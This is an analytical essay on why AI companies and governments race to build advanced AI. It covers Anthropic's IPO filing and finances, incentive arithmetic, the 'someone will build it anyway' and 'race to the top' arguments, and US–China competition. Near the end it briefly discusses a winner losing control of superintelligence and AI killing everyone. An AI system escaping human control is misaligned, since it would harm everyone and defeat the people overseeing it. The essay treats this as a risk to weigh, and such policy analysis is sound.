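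Anthropic's founders gave up only part of their control when they sold shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing with the US securities regulator, describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its directors. The seven founders together hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The share pays them nothing and serves only to give them control. It protects the company from shareholders who might want it to cut back on safety, but it also prevents those shareholders from outvoting the founders if the founders become reckless.

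The trust is supposed to guard against that, but its power is limited. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the original filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who pointed out that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions.

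### How computing bills turn into deadlines

Even if the people running an AI company wanted neither money nor power, they would still have to pay for its computers. Donors will not give enough, so the company turns to investors, who expect revenue to grow. Revenue depends on having a model that customers prefer to those of competitors. The company therefore has a reason to release its next model sooner and spend less time testing it, whatever its leaders want.

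OpenAI is an example of the pressure that investors can put on an AI company. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was nearly $7 billion and its operating loss was $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. It has signed computing deals on the assumption that its annual revenue will eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Sales had grown by 18% in three months, which would be fast for most companies, but Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that investors were alarmed because growth had slowed. OpenAI and Anthropic were also in a price war with Chinese competitors, some of whose models were only slightly less advanced.

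Anthropic is in better financial shape, but it has made even larger promises. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports these figures from the company's filing.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
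| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to computing power bought under expensive short-term contracts. Its net loss for the third quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. A more important figure is the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and nearly 90 times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost.

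A company can make such commitments only if it expects to become much bigger. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market" was more than $30 trillion. That is the revenue it would earn in a year if it captured every possible sale, not a forecast, and it equals about a quarter of the world's annual output. A market probably couldn't be that large unless AI did much of the work that employers now pay people to do, which is close to the definition of AGI. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, investors are funding the recursive self-improvement that worries Pachocki.

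There is less direct evidence that revenue targets lead to hasty releases than there is for the other links in the chain. Amodei himself has warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026) quotes this warning approvingly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

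Financial pressure is real, but it does not yet make slowing down impossible, at least for Anthropic. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover two years of operating expenses at the current rate without any revenue. It then raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If it held back a model for six months to test it, it would probably lose customers and some of its market value, but it would not run out of money.

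### A risk that pays the person who takes it

Even without pressure from investors, a decision can pay the people who make it and be a bad deal for everyone else. To use made-up numbers, suppose a founder owns 2% of a company worth $1 trillion and has to choose between releasing a new model now and testing it longer. Releasing it now would add $20 billion to the company's value and bring its customers another $20 billion in benefits. It would also add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that makes the company worthless and does $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year.

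| | Founder | Everyone together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from releasing now | $400 million | $40 billion |
| Average loss from the catastrophe | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Result | $380 million better off | $60 billion worse off |

Nearly all of the founder's expected loss comes from the 0.1% chance that the shares become worthless. The founder's share of the damage adds only about $12, because $100 trillion spread over 8.2 billion people is about $12,000 each, and the chance of losing it is 0.1%. The founder would gain on average at any risk below about 2%, but the world would gain only if the risk were below 0.04%. Fear of lawsuits would not close this gap, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and the damage here is a hundred times what the company is worth.

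The calculation changes if the catastrophe would also kill the founder. Someone with $20 billion has little use for another $400 million, and even a very selfish person might refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying to get it. Greed alone is therefore a poor explanation of why billionaires would take what they sincerely believe is a risk of human extinction. It is a better explanation when founders would survive the disaster or don't really believe their own warnings, and for employees, because $44 million would completely change their lives. The founder's fear of death also does little to protect everyone else, because a selfish founder considers only their own death and not the 8.2 billion deaths that society would count.

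### Evidence that money was not the main motive

Some people who are now rich from AI started working on it when it was far from clear that it would make anyone rich. Amodei told Kahn in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that in Anthropic's early days, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that when Microsoft first considered investing in OpenAI, most people at Microsoft were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that when OpenAI lost people, it was almost always over pay, so many of those who stayed could presumably have earned more elsewhere.

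This is decent evidence about why they began. But early shares in a start-up can appeal to people who want to be rich, and Brockman was thinking about his first billion when OpenAI was less than two years old. The evidence is much weaker on why they continue. A researcher who joined for the science in 2016 may find it harder to leave, or to argue for a pause, once they own $100 million in shares.

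There are also signs that some of them would give up money. In the "Honest Thoughts" email, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they were "happy to give up on the equity" and their personal control if that was what working with him required. Musk broke off the talks before anyone could test the offer. In the same email they made an admission that is rare in a negotiation, that money had distorted their judgment on a question they considered vital to the world. They wrote that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, so they had not pushed harder on control. They had thought their equity was good enough, "so why worry?"

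Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. If they do, they will give more than $100 billion in total and still have about $4 billion each. The company also spent $2 billion in the third quarter on matching its employees' donations. It has tried to screen out people who come for the money, and Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that it asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Pledging is easier than giving, but it would be odd for someone mainly interested in being rich to make such a pledge. The pledges don't reduce the company's need for capital, and the founders keep their 50.1% of the votes.

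OpenAI's main defence, as Altman testified, is that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. The record from 2018 largely supports him. Brockman told Musk that people had an appetite for donating to OpenAI but a "very large appetite" for investing in it. Musk thought donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Karan Girotra of Cornell Tech, who says that non-profit money can pay for big things but that AI was then a very uncertain bet. OpenAI also needed shares to attract researchers whom Google could pay more. None of this required Brockman to hold a stake now worth almost $30 billion, but investors and researchers would probably have expected the founders to own a good part of the company.

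Because of the cost of computers, OpenAI almost certainly had to sell shares to stay at the frontier. That cost does not show whether it needed to stay there. A non-profit that could not afford to build AGI could have studied how to make it safe, or argued against building it. Musk thought that without a dramatic change, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Altman had written to him in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would almost certainly come anyway and that someone other than Google should get there first.

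## The case that someone will build it anyway, so careful people should

Altman sent that email on the evening of 25 May 2015. He had been considering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran, and expected it to attract many of the 50 best researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, while its builders would earn what they might have made at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit.

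In a few lines, Altman went from a prediction about AI to a plan for building it himself. Much of the industry has since reasoned the same way. If the prediction is right and the builder is more careful than the alternatives, staying out of AI on principle could make a catastrophe more likely.

### Four companies founded as safer alternatives

Altman's email did not explain what was wrong with Google, but Musk did in 2016. He wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if it won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. OpenAI was supposed to prevent this by spreading the technology widely. A month after his first email, Altman had told Musk that the new lab should try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment",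 which he thought was the safest option.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI about five years later. Amodei writes that he had long wondered whether to work on AI at all. He came to think that a company that built AI carefully, and that others imitated, could make the total risk lower than if the company had never existed. This is a counterfactual claim, because it depends on what would have happened if the actor had chosen otherwise.

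Musk gave a similar account of xAI in July 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he said he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way" after seeing that development was unlikely to slow down soon. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman* (Hagy, 2023) quotes him saying that AGI looked certain enough that he had two choices, "either be a spectator or a participant". He also said he did not want one company to dominate AI, and that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". By November he was advertising xAI's first model as the best in existence in some important respects.

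Ilya Sutskever, who had warned Musk in 2017 about an AGI dictatorship, left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with two co-founders. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which Sutskever said would keep it out of a "competitive rat race" (GZERO Media, *What is “safe” superintelligence?*). In their launch statement, the founders wrote that superintelligence was "within reach" and that they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but they did not argue that others would build it anyway (Safe Superintelligence).

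| Company | Founded | Alternative to | Why it was supposed to be safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Google and DeepMind | A non-profit would share the technology widely |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | It would build AI carefully and set an example |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI and other leading labs | Its AI would seek the truth, and no single company would dominate |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Labs that sell products | It would have no products to rush |

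These founders could all have been right about the labs they left or feared, and a lab founded in 2024 may well be more careful than one founded in 2015. But none of the newer labs replaced the ones before it. OpenAI's founders worried mainly about one leading lab. There are now at least five, and four of them exist partly because someone distrusted an earlier one.

The features meant to make the newcomers safer have also been hard to keep. OpenAI had a for-profit company within four years. When Safe Superintelligence launched, Hetzner (2024) noted that it was unclear how the company would pay its bills and earn a return for investors. In November 2025 Sutskever softened his original plan, saying that even a "straight shot" at superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually (Marketing AI Institute). Gradual release may well be safer, but it would expose the company to some of the pressures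 it was designed to avoid. Its investors have been patient so far. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that the company was valued at $32 billion with no product or revenue, and that a new investment from the chip maker Nvidia would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

### Three arguments that people run together

People use "someone will build it anyway" to make three different arguments, which need different evidence.

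One claim is that my part makes no difference. When Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he regretted his life's work, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune (2023)). The excuse depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if a person or company did not. Suppose an engineer turns down a job at an AI company and the next of 500 applicants takes it. The company probably still builds much the same models at about the same time, so the argument has some force for her. It has less force for a scientist with unusual ideas, and even less for a founder who raises billions of dollars that might have gone into something else. The argument also doesn't depend on being careful, since a reckless engineer could use it just as well.

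The argument "better us than them" is more ambitious than Hinton's excuse because it requires the builder to make a difference. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its AI's character, Askell and Carlsmith describe the company as making a "calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This doesn't combine well with Hinton's excuse, since a company that is fully replaceable can't make AI any safer by joining. A company with enough influence to improve the outcome could also make it worse.

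The third argument is that a company needs to be at the frontier to influence what happens there. Musk said that "as a spectator, one can't do much to influence the outcome". Pachocki makes the same argument about OpenAI's need for computing power. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and have more effect on policy and industry norms. A company could accept this argument even if it was sure it would never be the first to build AGI.

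The influence argument is hard to judge because people can influence AI without building it. Hinton got a large audience for his warnings by leaving Google. But some safety research needs the newest models, because older ones may lack the abilities or faults that researchers want to study. A company that trains such a model can study it before anyone else and decide how to release it, while outside researchers usually have to ask for access. This is a good reason for some careful people to have access to frontier models, but it doesn't show that they should start a company and train their own.

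### "Better us than them" as a list of premises

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Somebody will almost certainly build advanced AI, whether or not we do.
2. The risk of catastrophe depends on who builds it and how.
3. We would build it more safely than the others.
4. If we join, we have a real chance of building it first.
5. Our joining will not make the others so much more dangerous that it cancels the benefit.
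6. So the total risk is lower if we join.

Whether the first premise is true is a large question, and so is whether a lower total risk would excuse the company that takes part. In his email, Altman asserted the first premise and implied the next three. He wrote nothing about the fifth, though a new competitor was an obvious reason for Google to hurry.

The premises can be combined into a condition. Let q be the chance that somebody builds advanced AI if we stay out, and q′ the chance if we join. Let w be our chance of being first if we join. The risk of catastrophe is r_us if we are first. If someone else is first, it is r_others when we have stayed out and r_others′ when they have had to compete with us. Joining lowers the total risk only if

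q′ × (w × r_us + (1 − w) × r_others′) < q × r_others

The next table uses made-up numbers. If we stay out, there is a 95% chance that someone builds advanced AI and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, so the total risk is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%. In the other rows we join, which makes it certain that someone builds it.

| Case | w | r_us | r_others′ | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| We stay out | – | – | – | 19% |
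| We join and the others carry on as before | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| We join and the others hurry | 30% | 10% | 24% | 19.8% |
| We join but are less careful than we thought | 30% | 18% | 20% | 19.4% |
| We join and the others copy our safety practices | 30% | 10% | 15% | 13.5% |
| We join and are never first, but the others copy us | 0% | – | 15% | 15% |

If the others carry on as before, joining helps, even though it makes advanced AI more likely. But the benefit is small enough that it would disappear if our entry raised the others' risk from 20% to just under 23%. Even if the others didn't react at all, our own risk would have to be below about 17% for joining to help, so being slightly more careful than they are would not be enough.

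The first premise is worded confidently, but the argument depends on how likely it is to be true. If the chance of somebody else building advanced AI were 80% instead of 95%, the total risk without the company would be 16%, and its joining would make things worse even if the others carried on as before. Advanced AI doesn't have to be inevitable for the company's argument to work, but with these numbers the chance has to be above 85%.

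No company can measure these quantities well, and the people estimating them are usually the ones who want to join. The Longterm Wiki, which models Anthropic's effect on AI risk, calls the company's net impact contested. In its model, the impact is clearly positive in optimistic scenarios but negative in pessimistic ones because of racing.

In at least one case, a newcomer seems to have made an older lab hurry. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from getting to AGI first, but their release of ChatGPT set off the commercial race that Hassabis regrets, which includes his own lab at Google. We can't tell from this how much more dangerous Google's AI became, but it is evidence against assuming that existing labs will carry on as before when a new one enters.

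### When the first AI is not the only dangerous one

The condition assumes that whoever builds advanced AI first determines the outcome. That assumption fit Musk and Altman's fear in 2015 that one lab would get AGI and use it to rule everyone else. It fits less well if several companies build similar systems within months of one another and any of those systems could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose that we and one other company both build advanced AI, and that our system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and theirs has a 20% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%. Without our system, it would have been 20%. Although our system is half as likely to cause a catastrophe as theirs, building it still makes things worse, because it adds to the risk from their system without replacing it.

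To break even in this version, our joining would have to cut the risk from the other company's AI from 20% to 10%. This could happen if, as Amodei thinks is likely, carefully built AI systems are among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. They might find security flaws before an attacker does, for example. The argument would then depend mostly on defence, and being first would matter much less than having a strong system available when a dangerous one appeared.

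Neither version is obviously right. The original condition is closer to the truth if advanced AI gives its first owner a lasting advantage. If several companies stay closely matched, as they have so far, the risks probably add up more like they do here.

### The race to the top

Amodei has a different answer, which is that a careful company can make other developers more careful. He calls this the "race to the top", the opposite of a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety so as not to fall behind. He writes that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It is therefore closer to the argument about influence than to "better us than them", although people often use "race to the top" for both.

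A careful company is supposed to influence the rest of the industry in several ways. Anthropic, for example, might publish a new safety method that other companies adopt. A responsible practice might attract talented researchers, so competitors would match it to avoid losing them. Detailed public reports about the risks could help people outside the company oversee the industry.

For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He sees similar effects, though less often, with customers and the media, and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody directs them.

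This is plausible, particularly because a few researchers are extremely valuable to these companies. But it is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism should also work best for practices that employees or customers like and that cost little.

Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has handled this imperfectly and made many mistakes, though he believes its record supports the strategy overall. In the condition above, a leading company's example lowers r_others′ and its speed raises it, and joining is justified only if the first effect is large enough. He also notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. A company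 that mainly wanted to set an example might therefore stay slightly behind, accepting less influence so as to put less pressure on the others.

### Whether rivals have copied Anthropic

The best evidence for the race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards.

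Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its February review of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also introduced classifiers like Anthropic's, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with biological weapons. Anthropic says the principles behind these voluntary policies helped inform early laws. California, New York and the European Union have moved to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

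That is a respectable record for a voluntary policy, but Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was also promoting the idea in 2023, so other companies might have adopted it without Anthropic. Publishing a framework also costs a company much less than holding back a profitable model because of one.

According to the same review, Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act by showing them evidence that a model had reached one of the policy's thresholds. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available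 by the time such studies finish.

Cost was another problem. Anthropic had managed by itself to introduce safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at a reasonable cost, but it now thinks the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting a model from the world's most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The revised policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it believes the whole industry should do. Many of Anthropic's own goals, previously hard commitments, are now public targets on which it will grade its progress.

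Rivals could copy this change as well, so a company whose example can raise standards across the industry can also lower them. GovAI hopes rivals will adopt the new policy's regular risk reports, but worries they will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice.

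A newer test began in autumn 2026, when Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to do this without waiting for the others. He reports that it has since started working with such evaluators, and that a White House accord on superintelligence has called for similar steps across the industry. The accord is a sign of influence on policy, but it would be better evidence of a race to the top if competitors voluntarily gave evaluators the same access.

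So far, rivals seem to have copied the practices that one company could sustain on its own. In the made-up example, a company that was never first would be worth having if it lowered the others' risk from 20% to just below 19%, and the frameworks and classifiers might conceivably have reduced risk by that much. But the reduction has to be larger than any risk Anthropic has added by speeding up the field, and nobody has measured either effect.

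### What would make a careful company stop

A company that builds dangerous technology only because of its circumstances should be able to say which circumstances would change its mind. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, an essay on an online forum, proposes that companies do this publicly by stating that AGI could cause human extinction, explaining why they are building it anyway, and naming specific observations that would make them strongly consider stopping. One reader objected that a company that did this alone might lose customers and attract regulators, while less candid competitors suffered less. Another doubted that the company would suffer much, since Amodei had already given a high estimate of the danger in public without any obvious harm to Anthropic's business.

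Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This condition covers the risk from Anthropic's own models. The argument for joining could also fail if competitors were willing to stop, or if Anthropic's presence was making them more reckless on balance, despite the example it set. Anthropic could decide in advance what would count as enough evidence of either. It would then be much easier to tell whether Anthropic was using "someone will build it anyway" to make its decisions or only to justify them.

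Askell and Carlsmith write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They also say that Anthropic takes full responsibility for its actions, so they do not treat its competitors' behaviour as an excuse. Even if those competitors all agreed to slow down, Amodei would still have a reason to refuse to stop, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

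## The case for beating rival nations

Amodei thinks that the countries with the best AI could dominate all the others, and he wants those countries to be democracies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the "entente strategy" he proposed in 2024, in which allied democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to the best chips. Authoritarian countries could then liberalise and share the economic benefits, or face a much stronger military alliance. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the phrase from his essay.

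In September 2026, Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause AI development. He said the same day that if China won, "there is no day after tomorrow" (ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026)). According to a longer account in Chinese, 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), he added that even a $1.5 trillion defence budget would not matter.

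Democrats had reached much the same view. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) recounts its two reporters' private conversations with senior Biden officials, who said that every move on AI was meant to keep China from getting there first. These conversations are better evidence of what officials believed than their speeches are, though the officials were still talking to reporters. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, also thought Trump should try to agree on a global framework for AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping.

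The argument depends on what happens when AI takes over AI research. Suppose it made that research ten times faster. A country that reached this point eight months before its rival would make what used to be 80 months of progress before the rival's research sped up. It might use that progress to build huge swarms of drones, break into its rival's military computers, and design missile defences good enough to make nuclear weapons useless. Philosophers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it is big enough to let its owner take over the world. If an authoritarian government got one, it might never lose power.

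Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety. He also argued that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer to share the benefits of AI with China and promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China accepted limits on dangerous AI. Bessent made a related point in May 2026, when he said China was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This version of the argument appeals to people who are very worried about AI, because they can see winning as a way to slow down later.

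### What the argument assumes

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the argument: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it will have a decisive advantage, a country's security depends heavily on who controls it, and a rival is racing or soon will be. Few people in the industry now dispute the first. The argument must also assume that racing would make a country more likely to win and that the winner could control what it had built.

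Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to get AGI before anyone else, and so avoids rules that might slow it down and tries to hold its competitors back. A country can want good AI and spend a lot on it without racing in this sense.

### How decisive a lead would be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI capability as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15 but have no such advantage over one at level 29. The winner would therefore need a long lead, which is hard to keep. AI companies cannot reliably stop a well-funded state from stealing their models. A competitor can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. In July 2026 Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese models if the administration found that their makers had stolen from American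 companies (Quartz, 2026).

If AI research speeds up tenfold, a lead of months might be enough after all. But that would give the country that is behind a strong reason to attack before it is too late. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think officials are unlikely to start a war over something they regard as science fiction, but that war would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there would be even more dangerous than one today.

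The case for racing has a problem whether AI gives the leading country a modest advantage or a decisive one. Coming second is not a disaster if the advantage is modest, but if it is decisive, the leader may have to fight a nuclear power to keep it.

It also matters whether the winner would use its power well. An argument from national self-interest applies equally to China and the United States, so anyone who thinks an American win would be better for the world needs a further reason. The usual reason is that democracies have elections, courts and a free press, and are less likely to use overwhelming power to oppress people. That seems right, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in the United States. The checks that make a democracy safer depend partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, and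 AI could replace many of them.

### Whether China is racing

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its most detailed national strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and other industries, partly to help an ageing country grow, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term suggests a general-purpose tool more than a machine that equals people. Transformer reports that the government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as it would probably need to for a state AGI project.

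The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI, but they have had much less money to pursue it than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while OpenAI got $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI, and think an AI needs to learn about the physical world through a body.

One reading of this evidence is that China treats AI like electricity, as something to spread through the economy, and that American companies and officials have wrongly assumed China's aims are the same as their own. Rendall and colleagues favour this reading, as does Transformer. Both rely heavily on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper on which Transformer's article is based, so they are not independent sources.

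The other reading is that China would race if it could. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it wouldn't make sense for them to bet everything on scaling. If so, their low spending is better evidence of their circumstances, which include American chip controls, than of their aims. A government that was racing would also have good reasons not to announce it.

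Some of the older evidence against a race is also getting weaker. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that there was no race yet, partly because anyone could download many of the frontier models. By July 2026 both governments were considering blocking access to their best AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain: Three big AI trends collide* (2026).

On balance, the public evidence suggests that China's government was not racing for superintelligence, at least until recently, while several Chinese companies were trying to build AGI with the resources they had. But this doesn't refute Bessent's claim that the Chinese "won't pause", because a company that is only trying to make good products will still overtake a competitor that stops. Showing that China would keep developing AI is therefore enough to rule out a long pause by the United States alone, but Bessent would have to show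 that China is trying to win to justify racing at full speed.

### How far behind China is

How long the United States could safely pause depends on the size of its lead. In the spring of 2026, the US Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best American models (Axios, *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a different measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These figures are hard to compare, because a small difference in test scores can still take months to close. Bessent has described China as "trailing substantially", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*.

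Chips are the main reason for the gap, and US policy on them has been inconsistent. The Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced chips and the tools for making them. The Trump administration let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chip under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing either. Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country" (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025)).

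The two sides of this argument mean different things by winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). By that standard, selling chips to China is a way of winning. But a contest for customers never ends, and leading in one particular year doesn't let a country rule the world. Krishnan's version of the race therefore gives much less reason to take risks than Bessent's.

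The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips again in November 2026, around the time Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and analysts expected the new curbs to strain the fragile truce between the two countries (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left their dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

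### Whether racing would help the United States win

A country can extend its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Chip controls slow the rival without requiring any American company to cut its safety work. If the controls are effective, the United States can be more careful without losing its lead, so someone who supports them out of fear of China has less reason to oppose safety rules at home. Amodei is consistent in wanting both strict controls and slower progress at the frontier.

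Speeding up is a less reliable way to extend the lead. If China can steal or distil American models, faster American progress also gives it better models to copy. Racing may persuade China to race too. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI plan by writing that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". When the plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said it had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Chip controls could provoke China as well, and they give it a reason to develop its own chips.

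There is some evidence that China would be willing to limit the competition. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi gives up little by calling for coordination, particularly when his country is behind. Neither side has offered to slow down,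 but it is hard to know what China would accept if the United States doesn't ask.

### Whether the winner could control it

The argument compares a world in which the United States controls superintelligence with one in which China does, but leaves out the possibility that nobody controls it. If the first country to build it can't control it, it hardly matters which country that is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

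Whether racing is worth the risk depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be compared with losing control of superintelligence. Suppose, as a made-up example, that if the United States doesn't race, there is a 10% chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If nobody loses control, the United States wins 70% of the time and China 30%. Let *b* be how bad a Chinese victory would be, on a scale where an American victory is 0 and losing control is 1. The expected loss is then 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.30 × *b*). If racing raises the risk of losing control to 15% but cuts China's chance of winning if nobody does to 15%, the expected loss becomes 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.15 × *b*). Racing therefore lowers the expected loss only if *b* is more than about 0.35.

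| If the United States races | Risk of losing control | US chance of winning if nobody loses control | Racing is better only if *b* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It pulls further ahead | 15% | 85% | 0.35 |
| It pulls further ahead but cuts more corners | 20% | 85% | 0.67 |
| China races too, so the lead grows little | 15% | 75% | 0.87 |

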